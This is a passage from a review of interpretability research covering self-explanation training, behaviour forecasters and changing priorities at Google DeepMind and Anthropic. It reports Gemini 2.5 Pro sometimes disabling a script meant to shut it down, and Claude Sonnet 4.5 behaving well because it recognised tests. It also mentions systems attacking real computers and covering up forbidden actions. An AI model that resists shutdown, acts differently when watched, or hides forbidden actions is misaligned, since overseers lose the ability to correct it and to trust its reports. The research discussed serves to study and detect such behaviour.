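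Training the models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. The smaller model became no better at attributing its answers to hints. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but misled strong readers, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that often didn't occur.

Prediction doesn't require an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained copies of reasoning models to read a single written chain of reasoning and output numbers. One forecaster estimated how often the model would repeat its answer on another run. Another estimated how much less often the model would give that answer with each part of the prompt deleted in turn. The researchers obtained the correct values by running the model ten times on the original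 prompt and ten times on each shortened version.

The forecasters predicted more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same reasoning, using less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation. The forecasters had an advantage because they had trained on the model's past behaviour and the larger models had not. Still, the result shows that written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that a fluent reader misses. A user could learn from a forecaster that an answer is unstable and depends on the second sentence of the prompt, but not why that sentence matters.

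### What interpretability teams now aim for

In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations. In hindsight, they couldn't say what a slightly smaller error meant for anyone who wanted to use an SAE. They learned more from proxy tasks, which stand in for a more important goal and have a clear measure of success. They now recommend starting with such a task and trying the simplest methods first, including those that don't look inside the model.

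In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and concluded, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests, so reading its output was not enough. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things about a model, such as a hidden goal, but not useful enough to justify the effort the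 field had put into them.

Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly aims to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, but it also does more basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey points to recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its context influenced its decision. CHIVE tested the second kind of question and found no benefit from three of the main tools for reading activations.

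*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but their results have to compete with easier methods that ignore the internals. Work then survives if it scores well, even if it produces little understanding. The critique counts NLAs as failures on both measures, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it reports. The auditing results partly answer this, since the NLA helped agents find a root cause they otherwise missed.

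A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected more broadly that almost nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have justified their work by its later applications. Smith and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. They don't argue for abandoning full reverse-engineering.

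CHIVE's negative result could support either side. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal relationships may be present in the activations, in which case better tools or training could bring them out. Alternatively, activations may never contain enough information about causes, so researchers would have to study the weights or the circuits that connect a model's components. This second possibility would be a practical reason to continue with decomposition, but CHIVE didn't test any method that traces circuits.
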